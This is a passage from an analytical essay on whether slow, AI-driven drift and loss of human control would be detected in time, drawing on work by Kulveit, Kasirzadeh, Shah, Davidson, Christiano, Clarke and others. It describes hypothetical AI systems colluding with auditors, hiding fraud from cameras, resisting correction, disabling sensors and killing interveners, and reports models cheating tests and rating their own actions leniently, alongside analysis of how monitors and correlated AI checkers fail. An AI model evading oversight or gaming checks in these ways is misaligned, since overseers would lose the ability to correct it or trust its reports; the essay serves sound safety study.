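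Such fixes can help or harm, depending on what they remove. Suppose developers catch an AI system telling customers ten kinds of lie. If they correct whatever made it lie, they remove the danger, though they also lose some warnings. If they only train it not to tell those ten lies, they lose the warnings while whatever made it lie remains.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process they called *gradual disempowerment*. Companies and states serve people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. If AI did the work, that need would disappear, and people would gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. Each loss would make the others harder to resist. For example, a state that no longer depended on its citizens could use AI to shape what they read and watch, making it harder for them to organize. In their account, this could happen even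 if no AI system planned a takeover and every system did what its developers intended.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk *accumulative* if many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure household devices have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response.

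A small calculation shows why such erosion is hard to see. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than its safety margin. The margin starts at 30 and shrinks by 2 a year, and a shock of 10 hits every year. The society survives for nine years, so a count of collapses stays at zero while the margin shrinks. In year ten the margin is down to 10, and the same shock causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that people can use the complexity of the problem to work out what to monitor, such as how harms in one sector compound those in another. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would show that one was near, so the monitoring she describes still has to be developed.

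Noticing the drift would also require a definition of what people are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people had given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which might allow forecasting or long-term studies to detect it. Without such a definition, V(t) in the formula for the gap is undefined, and nobody can build a second measure of it.

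*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, defines disempowerment for individual users. Deferring to a chatbot is disempowering only if the person ends up with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. Researchers can look for signs of this in conversations. But even from a perfect count of those signs, they would learn little about how much influence people have over a government or an economy, which is the influence Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

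### Why people might notice

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student and now leading work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave one of the clearest statements of the opposing view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019. He guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about that risk. This was mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and developers would learn from the minor failures. He put the chance of doom at around 70% if AI instead went from below human ability to far above it within a week.

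Shah also expected developers to correct the causes of failures instead of hiding the symptoms. As evidence, he cited the large amount of fairness research that followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal and removed that signal, but it also had to tell its coding tool not to mention them.

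The 90% estimate covers only AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Shah thought such a system would have to deceive people, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had caught similar deception earlier. He conceded that people might instead slowly hand the economy to AI systems that did the work better, and find that they had lost control of the future even though no system had deceived them. That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, so Shah's argument about deception doesn't apply to their scenario.

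His more recent view is similar but more qualified. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, he said that developers would see many of the problems in advance and act on them. He added that their methods must still work when AI systems become able to take over, because a system that knew where this point was could behave well until it got there. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Shah also expects safety research to keep pace even if AI starts to speed up its own development, but doubts that governance will. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, according to a passage from the interview quoted in *rohin shah on agi safety*, so it does not try to foresee every later problem.

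Google DeepMind builds part of its safety strategy on a similar assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it *approximate continuity*: AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken beliefs as abilities improve. The strategy still requires foresight, and wider safety margins where progress is less predictable.

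The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have even more time. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology. Institutions could adapt along the way. They think slow harms such as rising inequality and loss of trust matter more if AI is a normal technology. If they are right, people would have time to look for a gap but would still need a way to measure it.

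### A task whose harm everyone would miss

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, suggested that more capable AI systems would seem to do every task well, and that people would rarely see any harm the systems might be causing. A reader doubted this, arguing that people notice when a self-driving car crashes or a program breaks a website, and that if an AI system makes money for its owner by stealing it, the victim or the bank will notice. The reader asked for an example of a common task whose harm everyone would fail to notice for months or years.

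Karnofsky replied that this happens often among human workers. Programmers cut corners and leave faults that are found much later, if at all, and officials who seem loyal plot coups. The reader answered that these cases differ, because a program can contain an unnoticed fault that nobody intended, while a plotter has to understand who is watching and what to hide from them.

The reader was right about that difference, but harm can stay hidden without a plot if the result arrives late or the person who receives it is satisfied. Crashed cars and broken websites are easy to notice because the result appears at once and somebody wants a different one. Predicting which borrowers will repay is one task that fits the request, because defaults can take years to show up. Scoring programming skill with a flawed test is another, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

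The word "everyone" is also too strong. A gap can persist even if some people notice it, as long as the people able to correct it don't learn of it or don't act. When another participant mentioned social media, the reader replied that some people must have realized the problem as soon as extreme videos appeared in their recommendations. That is probably true, but some people also realized that Madoff was a fraud years before anyone stopped him.

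### Replies to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, answered Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025. He accepts that people may no longer earn wages, but argues that some will still own the companies and machines and so receive the income. These owners will also choose what culture to pay for. Davidson therefore thinks a small elite could end up with nearly all the power, but he finds it hard to see how that elite would then lose it. A few dozen leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course.

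Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long, serving people's interests imperfectly without trying to seize power. Developers could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on the problem for years. Those systems would solve it if they were good enough, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered after developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

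A reply in support of Kulveit and colleagues questions whether legal ownership means control. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in what was charged and could spend the proceeds. The king no longer decides either. Similarly, income could keep arriving in people's names while they lost any say over how it was earned or spent. People's legal share of wealth would then be a proxy for their control, and it could stay at 100% while that control declined.

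Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's response. Their scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it, so people mostly watch as they lose power. People have often fought disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters negotiated rules on the use of AI in 2023.

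This is a fair criticism of any forecast that leaves out resistance. But protest is an unreliable way to detect a gap, because people respond to what they believe is happening. Jedlička makes this point about layoffs, where the public's view of who is to blame matters more than whether AI caused them. A movement could therefore campaign against a harmless use of AI and overlook a damaging one.

### "It is gradual, so people will notice"

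Davidson comes closest to this inference. He argues that by the time a takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to respond, whereas people will understand gradual disempowerment much better as it starts to happen. He suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until then.

Slowness does help if someone is already measuring the right thing. Suppose the school examiner gives pupils an unfamiliar test every month, and the damage becomes irreversible once the gap reaches 12 points. If the gap grows by 0.25 points a month, it reaches 12 in 48 months. The alarm comes after about 35 months, which leaves more than a year to act. If the gap grows by 1 point a month, it reaches 12 in a year, and the alarm comes two months too late.

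The advantage disappears if the examiner compares each result with a moving average, which drifts along with the gap, or sees only the published marks.

Gradual progress can also be fast. Approximate continuity concerns how much AI improves for a given amount of computing power and research effort. If AI systems did much of the research, that effort could grow enormously in a few months. Suppose research ran four times as fast, and a gap that had grown by 0.25 points a month now grew by 1 point. Progress would be just as continuous, but the monthly test would detect the gap too late. Shah also distinguishes progress relative to inputs from progress over calendar time, though he expects such an acceleration to take years.

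The inference would be sound if people with the power to act also had an independent, fixed measure of the target, and could use it to detect the drift while they still had time to respond. Davidson's truthful AI advisers would provide something like that. When he tries to build the strongest case against his own view, he removes them. In that case, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies sell what people prefer. Those who want the truth can see what is happening, but everyone else takes their warnings as attacks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

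### "Past failures were sudden, so this one will announce itself"

One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose their power through a subtle process. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI of France was executed. On this view, AI systems would presumably have to defeat some governments violently before others surrendered quietly.

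The violent episodes were real, but a list of sudden losses of power leaves out those that had no memorable date. Much of what remained of the British monarch's power went more quietly. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse consent to a bill passed by Parliament, in 1708. Nobody could have known that year that it was the last time, and it would be hard to say when refusal stopped being a real possibility.

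Many financial failures also seem sudden only because of when people found out. Satyam's chairman announced the company's failure in a letter, after at least five years in which its accounts had shown no sign of it. The inference works only if drift caused by AI produces an obvious event early, while people can still correct it. Shah comes closest to supplying that premise when he says that small failures will come before large ones. He bases this on gradual improvement, not on the record of past failures.

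His premise is most plausible for failures in which an identifiable person loses something, as in theft. It is less plausible when the people affected like what they are getting. Even an early and obvious warning may not be enough, since the textile workers of 1811 knew exactly what the machines were doing to them and failed to stop the machines.

### "Nothing has blown up, so nothing has drifted"

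Robert Wiblin told Shah in their interview that most optimists are hopeful mainly because today's AI models seem helpful and easy to steer. This argument comes close to inferring safety from the absence of a disaster, and Shah does not accept it. He worries about systems that people can no longer supervise because they cannot follow the reasoning, and he thinks success with today's models is little evidence about those systems.

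How much the absence of bad news should reassure anyone depends on how likely bad news would be if something were wrong. Suppose someone starts with a 15% belief that AI has already caused a serious hidden drift in some institution. Suppose also that such a drift would have come to light by now with a probability of one in three, the rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for fraud at large companies. In 1,000 imaginary cases, 150 have the drift. People have found it in 50 of them, which leaves 100 hidden. The other 850 have no drift and nothing to find. Silence therefore occurs in 950 cases, and 100 of those hide a drift:

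100 / 950 ≈ 10.5%.

After hearing no bad news, this person should still believe that there is about a 10.5% chance of hidden drift. The general formula, for an initial belief p and a chance d that drift would have come to light, is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Chance that drift would have come to light | Belief after silence, starting from 15% | Belief after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
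| 0 | 15% | 50% |
| One in three | 10.5% | 40% |
| Two in three | 5.6% | 25% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The absence of visible trouble is some evidence of safety in every row except the first, so pessimists are wrong to ignore it completely. But it is strong evidence only when people are looking hard for trouble. The one-in-three figure comes from companies with auditors and short sellers, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. If Christiano is right that developers will repair small failures and leave the cause in place, real drift is less likely to produce visible trouble, so seeing none is weaker evidence of safety.

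Five years without finding drift may be no better evidence against it than one. If each year brought an independent one-in-three chance of finding the drift, five years without a finding would reduce the 15% probability of drift to about 2.3%. But existing checks may always find a third of the possible kinds of drift and never find the others. In that case, the first year without a finding would reduce the probability to 10.5%, and it would stay there until a different kind of check also found nothing.

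The inference holds if any serious drift would almost certainly have caused a visible failure by now. That assumption is reasonable for a self-driving car that brakes too late, but much less so for a gradual loss of people's influence over their government, which nobody knows how to measure.

### "Past gaps all came to light in the end"

Every known case supports the claim that such gaps are eventually found, because nobody can cite a gap that is still undiscovered. Dyck and colleagues estimated that two thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden, but they could do so only because Arthur Andersen collapsed.

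Shah's remark about fairness has a little of this problem. The research that followed the discovery of unfair systems is good evidence that people respond to problems they know about, but it can't tell us how many problems remain undiscovered. Munger came closer to the full inference when he reasoned that somebody is almost sure to discover a massive theft, but he applied it only to theft and thought honest waste could continue indefinitely.

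The missing premise is that some event will always force people to compare the measure with the target while they can still close the gap. For Madoff, that event was a demand for cash. Christiano describes a possible equivalent for AI, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated institutions under them ignore it. If the leaders tried to respond, they would have to rely on those same institutions, so they would discover the gap too late to close it.

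### "The news was sudden, so the change was sudden"

As with the school's marks, a slow decline and a collapse can produce the same headline. No participant in the dispute confuses the two outright, but some definitions make the confusion more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves "existential catastrophe" for one decisive moment and does not apply it to a series of smaller events that add up to something terrible. He is defining a term and makes no claim about what leads up to a catastrophe. But someone who sorted disasters by their decisive moment would classify Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario as a cyberattack and overlook the years of erosion before it.

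The mistake matters most when people decide what to repair. If they believe a problem began last week, they will undo whatever changed last week. That is why OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier version that also flattered people. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, survivors who blamed only the attack might rebuild the power grids with better security but not repair the weakened institutions.

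It is occasionally right to infer a sudden cause from a sudden complaint about a new model. Shah notes that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot between versions, even though abilities improve smoothly, because it depends on details of the last stages of training. To establish that the cause was sudden, someone has to run the same test on the earlier version and find nothing wrong.

### "Every crash had a hidden build-up, so there must be one now"

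Knight Capital's router had processed orders correctly until the morning it failed, so the pessimist is wrong to claim that every crash follows a hidden build-up. Even if every crash did, that would not show how common such build-ups are.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 institutions have a large hidden gap, and that a gap makes a crash much more likely.

| | Crash this year | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
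| Large hidden gap | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No large gap | 1 | 899 | 900 |

Ten of the eleven crashes, or 91%, followed a hidden build-up. Although 90% of institutions are hiding nothing, someone who studied only the crashes might conclude that almost all of them are hiding something. Estimating how many institutions have a hidden build-up now also requires the right-hand column, which counts those that have not crashed. The Andersen study provides a rough version of that count for corporate fraud, but nothing comparable exists for drift driven by AI.

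The build-up to an event also looks more obvious afterwards than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in an experiment published in 1975. Participants read a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some participants read only the background, while other groups were each also told a different ending that had supposedly happened. Fischhoff asked all of them how likely each ending had been, given the background.

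Participants who had heard no ending gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those who had heard that the British won gave it more than half. Hearing any of the other endings, including the false ones, had the same effect, and people also judged the facts that pointed to the ending they had heard to be more relevant. In further experiments Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the ending, but it still influenced their answers. Psychologists now call this *hindsight bias*.

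An investigator who knows that a company collapsed is prone to the same hindsight bias as someone who knows who won the war. An ambiguous email looks like a warning, and a steady profit margin looks suspicious. The investigator will tend to find a build-up even if the records would not have worried a careful reader at the time. Optimists are prone to this bias too, because a past crisis that looks obvious in hindsight encourages them to think they would recognize the next one.

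Fischhoff's experiment is consistent with build-ups being real. Satyam's money had been missing for years, regardless of how people later saw the warning signs. Bank confirmations are good evidence of a build-up because an investigator can subtract the confirmed balance from the reported one without judging how suspicious anything would have looked.

Kasirzadeh probably comes closest to the pessimist's inference, since her theory requires a long period of erosion before the collapse. But she presents it as a hypothesis about how a catastrophe could happen, and does not argue from past crashes that dangerous erosion must already be under way. Christiano also writes about where present trends could lead, as do Kulveit and colleagues. To conclude from any of these works that a large gap exists today, a reader would also have to assume that most institutions that look healthy have a hidden one.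 Only a search of institutions that have not failed could support that assumption.

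## Finding out in time when AI also does the checking

Discovering a gap helps only if there is still time to correct it. Suppose people discover a gap at time D, correcting it takes them a further time C, and the damage becomes permanent at time L. They find out in time only if

D + C < L.

The point of no return is therefore L − C, and it can pass while everything still looks repairable.

In the slower of the school's two drifts, the monthly test triggers an alarm after about 35 months, and the damage becomes permanent in month 48. If the board can replace the exam and retrain its teachers within six months, the point of no return is month 42, and the alarm comes in time. If the exam publisher and the teachers resist and the change takes 18 months, the pupils' knowledge declines at the same rate, but the point of no return is month 30, five months before the alarm.

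AI could find gaps between a measure and its goal sooner and speed up repairs. But if AI systems do both the work and the checking, people may find it harder to change course, and the checks may miss the same problems that were missed in the work.

### What makes it harder to change course

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) examines why people might fail to take back control from AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, even after some people see the harm. One reason is competition. A police chief who drops a biased crime-prediction program may see reported crime rise and lose the job, so each department keeps the program even if all would be better off without it. Companies that profit from such systems also lobby against regulating them. And people may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the systems increase the same figures that people cite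 as evidence that life is improving.

Clarke expects these three pressures mainly to delay correction, but gives two reasons why the delay could become permanent. If AI replaced most doctors and lawyers, society would probably close the schools that train them, and then it could not manage without AI. The AI systems might also resist correction, because switching them off would lower the scores they work to raise. In the inequality, disagreement postpones D, while competition, lobbying and dependence lengthen C. Resistance from AI systems could bring L forward.

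The closest historical parallel in the essay is the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori were the only people there in 1769, and by 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future. Trade with the British brought guns, and tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars. Knowing where the trade would lead would not have been enough to end it, because no tribe could safely stop alone. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive, and suggests also looking for cases where the same pressures did not lead to a permanent loss.

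Faster change makes people more likely to notice a problem but gives them less time to fix it. Clarke tentatively concludes that faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

Clarke thinks human institutions have one advantage, which is that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught. American police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. According to a podcast that Clarke cites, reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. The officers could explain what had happened, but Clarke worries that an AI system doing the same would be harder to catch because people cannot easily interpret how it works.

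But CompStat is a case where the tampering was discovered, and Dyck and colleagues' estimate for corporate fraud suggests that human institutions miss a good deal of tampering too.

### A failure that leaves no trace

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines an economy in which AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. People can no longer judge a factory design or an argument for an investment, so they judge by results. They check whether their accounts grow, whether products sell, and whether their cities survive in war games.

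At first, people discover the failures. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when trying to withdraw them. A factory's AI colludes with the automated auditors who value its output, producing an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it, so commanders think all is well.

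People respond sensibly. They penalize an adviser's AI heavily if an investment later turns out to be a fraud, and when someone corrects an audit, they train on the corrected figures. They audit the auditors, watch cities by satellite, and install so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on a hundred others. These measures eliminate the known kinds of fraud.

But training that penalizes discovered fraud rewards an AI system equally for being honest and for committing only frauds that nobody will discover. The new cameras have a similar weakness. They are a second measure at first, because the AI systems being watched gain nothing from what the cameras record. Once people train AI systems to keep anything bad from appearing on any camera, the cameras become part of the proxy.

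Meanwhile the economy gets more complicated, and machines build and maintain the cameras, the communication links and the rules for holding anyone responsible. Human watchdogs can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. They can take a factory apart, but they can't tell what the parts are for. An ordinary AI auditor reports no problem with the factory, while one trained to be sceptical always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way they understand.

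The AI systems forecast and prevent any disaster that a camera would record. The failure that finally happens does not appear in any report. Machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with permanent good news, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The point of no return comes much earlier in the story. For a while people still understand enough to shut the factories down and investigate, but a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. The ending doesn't surprise experts, because they have known for some time that they couldn't build better sensors.

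This story is conjecture, and Christiano presents it as an unusually bad case. In it, making AI safe is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The story takes about three years, which he finds a bit fast. He thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

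### Why fewer discoveries can mislead

The early part of the story depends on a selection effect that can occur without AI or any intention to deceive. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which 60 are easy to catch and 40 are hard. Each round of checking has a 50% chance of catching each easy flaw and a 5% chance of catching each hard one. Developers fix whatever they catch.

| Round | Flaws found | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left |
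|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 15 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 31.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 29.4 |

After five rounds, about 33 flaws remain, and 94% of them are hard. The next round finds only 2.5, which is 92% fewer than the 32 found in the first, although the number of flaws has fallen by only 67%. Developers who saw discoveries nearly halve each round might expect to find three or four more, about a tenth of the number actually left.

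They could notice the mistake if they kept checking. If discoveries kept halving, they would find about 0.1 flaws in round ten, but they actually find 1.3. This works only if the system stays the same for all ten rounds. A different kind of check would reveal the mistake sooner. One that caught hard flaws half the time would find more than 15 in its first round, which would show that the earlier decline came partly from the limits of the old check.

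There is some evidence of this in AI. EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared individual models' scores across successive reports by the company Anthropic, which tests models for misaligned behaviour with an automated auditing tool called Petri. When Anthropic retested an old, unchanged model with a newer version of Petri, the model usually scored worse. The older audits had probably missed some misbehaviour. But each report also used a different AI model as the judge, and a stricter judge would also have made the scores worse.

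EleutherAI also built a mathematical model of a contest between AI work that supports human oversight and AI work that undermines it. In the model, a problem is under control only once it has been found and fixed. At the start, monitors cover half of all misbehaviour and fixes cover about 28%. When EleutherAI ran the model under many different assumptions, 35% of the simulated futures ended well. Among futures where monitors saw no more misbehaviour than today by the time AI contributed as much as people to AI development, 60% ended well. But for every good future, there was a bad one whose visible record always stayed within two percentage points of the good one's.

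These percentages depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. For example, the starting assumption that monitors cover half of misbehaviour is a central guess from a range of 30 to 90%. The comparison of visible records is more useful than the odds because it shows how a clean record could occur in either kind of future.

### When AI systems check AI research

AI developers hope to use AI systems for much of the research on making later systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps estimate the chance that the next is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the chance looks low enough, developers deploy the new generation, which then helps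 assess its successor.

Nobody can safely measure this by giving a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results reflect the system's real behaviour. People often judge such questions badly. If developers use human approval to train AI systems to do research, the errors that survive will be the ones people tend to miss, as with the hard flaws above.

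Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For instance, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may have to rush through a huge amount of work, and some arguments for the safety of very advanced systems may be beyond human understanding.

Errors may also be more correlated than in human research, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Someone who treats the papers as independent will then be far too confident, even if every paper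 states its own uncertainty correctly.

Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not have time to correct its mistakes, because developers who trust an overoptimistic assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

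The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, though it cites evidence that current models misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. But people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and the idea that future ones will be harder to catch than human errors is conjecture.

Correlation between AI checkers is easier to measure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two chatbot answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They made ten judges by giving five small models two kinds of instructions each. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as n correlated ones is

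n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for these ten comes to about 3.5.

Better models shared even more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. A vote of this mixed group was right more often than a vote of the three leading models on safety-related answers (71.3% against 68.0%), but less often on general questions (91.5% against 93.3%).

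Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the trusted labels, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong wherever a label was wrong. Choosing between two answers is also much simpler than judging a safety assessment. It is unclear how much using a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one company and from several.

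Separating the checker from the author seems to help. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action both in a new conversation and as something the model had apparently just done itself. The models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions seemed to be their own. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. In another, the chance that a working piece of code scored higher than a faulty one fell from 99% to 89%.

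The bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's work, so using a fresh conversation or a different checker removes much of it. But developers could easily overlook the problem because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. The monitor then looks more reliable than it will be when it checks its own work.

### Why drift might not end in hiding

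Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examined the more general worry that AI systems might gradually stop behaving as their developers intend. The intended behavior depends on a very specific state, and many small changes, such as new memories, might move a system away from it. Developers correct the drift they detect, but systems whose drift goes undetected stay in use, so hidden misalignment could become common over time.

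Clymer and colleagues also raise a strong objection. Secretly having other goals while still passing every check is a very specific state, just as being aligned is, so random changes that lead a system away from alignment have no obvious reason to lead it there. They might if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, but Clymer and colleagues knew of no test of that idea.

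In a simulation of 10,000 AI agents that all started out aligned, selection removed the agents that drifted quickly. The remaining population therefore drifted more and more slowly, and the aligned share fell with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if it fell by 5 percentage points between step 1 and step 10, it would take until step 100 to fall by another 5. But when few agents were naturally slow to drift, much more misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

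Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment with real models, but the results were inconclusive. One model barely drifted, while misalignment in another rose and then fell. They judged the hypothesis "probably false" for the AI agents of the time and guessed that it would turn out either wrong or harmless, but they left open whether it would hold for more capable systems.

The narrow-target objection is strongest against random drift. It is weaker against Christiano's story, where training rewards any behaviour that avoids a bad report and so pushes systems towards failures that stay hidden. It does not apply to the 100-flaws example, because all the flaws were there from the start.

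### Whether AI-run institutions would be harder to inspect

In comments under Clarke's essay, Rohin Shah disputed that people would find it harder to catch AI systems tampering with measures. He pointed out that researchers can inspect an AI system much more closely than a human brain, so an institution should stay about as easy to understand if AI systems replace its employees one by one. He accepted that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was. But he thought by then it would probably be far too late to prevent the failure, so the earlier period matters more.

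Another commenter, Ofer, replied that people can more easily understand why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because they can ask the editor or the editor's colleagues. Clarke agreed with Shah that replacing individual people was the more relevant case, but doubted that AI systems would fit into human jobs. People start in junior roles and gain responsibility as they learn, whereas a company could copy its most capable AI system into every role. Competition might then favour an arrangement that outsiders couldn't understand.

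Shah agreed that this was possible. He expected AI systems of roughly human ability to divide up work much as people do and to communicate in ordinary language, but he called his own argument "not a particularly strong" one. The exchange is conjecture about institutions that did not exist in 2020. OpenAI later traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward signal, which gives some support to Shah's point about inspection, though its staff already knew which word to look for.

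### What automation does to each exposing event

The events that have exposed hidden gaps in the past would not all suffer equally from automation.

| Exposing event | Likely effect of automation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for cash | Mostly unchanged | Conjecture |
| Outside auditor | Stronger at searching records, weaker at trusting documents | Some evidence on tools and forgeries, little on results |
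| Changed test | Stronger for AI systems, uncertain elsewhere | Evidence from repeated audits of models |
| Insider tip | Weaker, unless AI systems report problems reliably | Conjecture, with some evidence on AI monitors |
| Physical outcome | Still informative, but perhaps too late | Evidence from past cases, conjecture about AI |

A client who tries to withdraw money to buy a house will find out whether the money is there, even if AI systems prepared the account statements. But better forecasts could help a fraudster delay discovery. A fund that keeps 5% of its clients' money in cash can keep paying them as long as they ask for less than that at once. An AI system might predict withdrawals that would exceed that amount, or talk clients out of them.

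Auditors already use automated tools widely. KPMG has one that scans millions of accounting entries for anomalies, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). A tool like that could compare two lenders' lists of collateral in minutes. But nobody knows how much such tools improve audits. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, reviewed the six largest firms and found that most had well-established ways of approving a tool before use but were still working out how to monitor its effect on audit quality (*Thematic Review*, 2025).

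AI has also made forgery easier. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has quickly become the most common way to fake receipts for expense claims. At Satyam, someone had to forge a bank statement every month. AI could now do this in seconds. Auditors can still ask the bank directly, which would have exposed the fraud at Satyam. Now that forgery is easier, they have more reason to get evidence from its source.

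Changing auditors would help less if every audit firm used the same AI model, because the new firm might miss the same problems as the old one. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) keeps the human auditor accountable for the result. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the guidance also suggests that firms consider having one language model review another's work. The correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues measured are a reason to choose the second model carefully and have people check a sample of its decisions.

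Changing the test works unusually well for AI, because developers can give a new test to an old model. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, old tests and records of how people used the models, so that later audits can estimate what earlier ones missed. This advantage shrinks if AI systems write both the old test and the new one and leave the same things out of both.

Tips depend on insiders who know what is going on. Suppose 20 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the same jobs and always make the same choice, the chance is only 5%. This uniformity would help if developers could train the model to report fraud reliably, because every copy would then report it, and the risk of being fired would not deter any of them. The leniency that Khullar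 and colleagues found suggests that developers should not rely on a model to report its own actions.

Physical outcomes are the hardest to fake. A car's exhaust contains the same gases whatever the official test found, and people can measure them with equipment that the carmaker did not build. In Christiano's story, measuring physical outcomes is the last check to fail, after machines have taken over the sensors too.

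But outcomes take time. A lender that wants to know how many borrowers default within two years has to wait two years, with or without AI. By then, a lender that issues 1,000 loans a month will have made 24,000, and an automated lender that issues 10,000 a month will have made 240,000, so the same delay allows ten times as many bad loans. For an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the first unmistakable outcome could be the catastrophe, leaving no time to correct anything.
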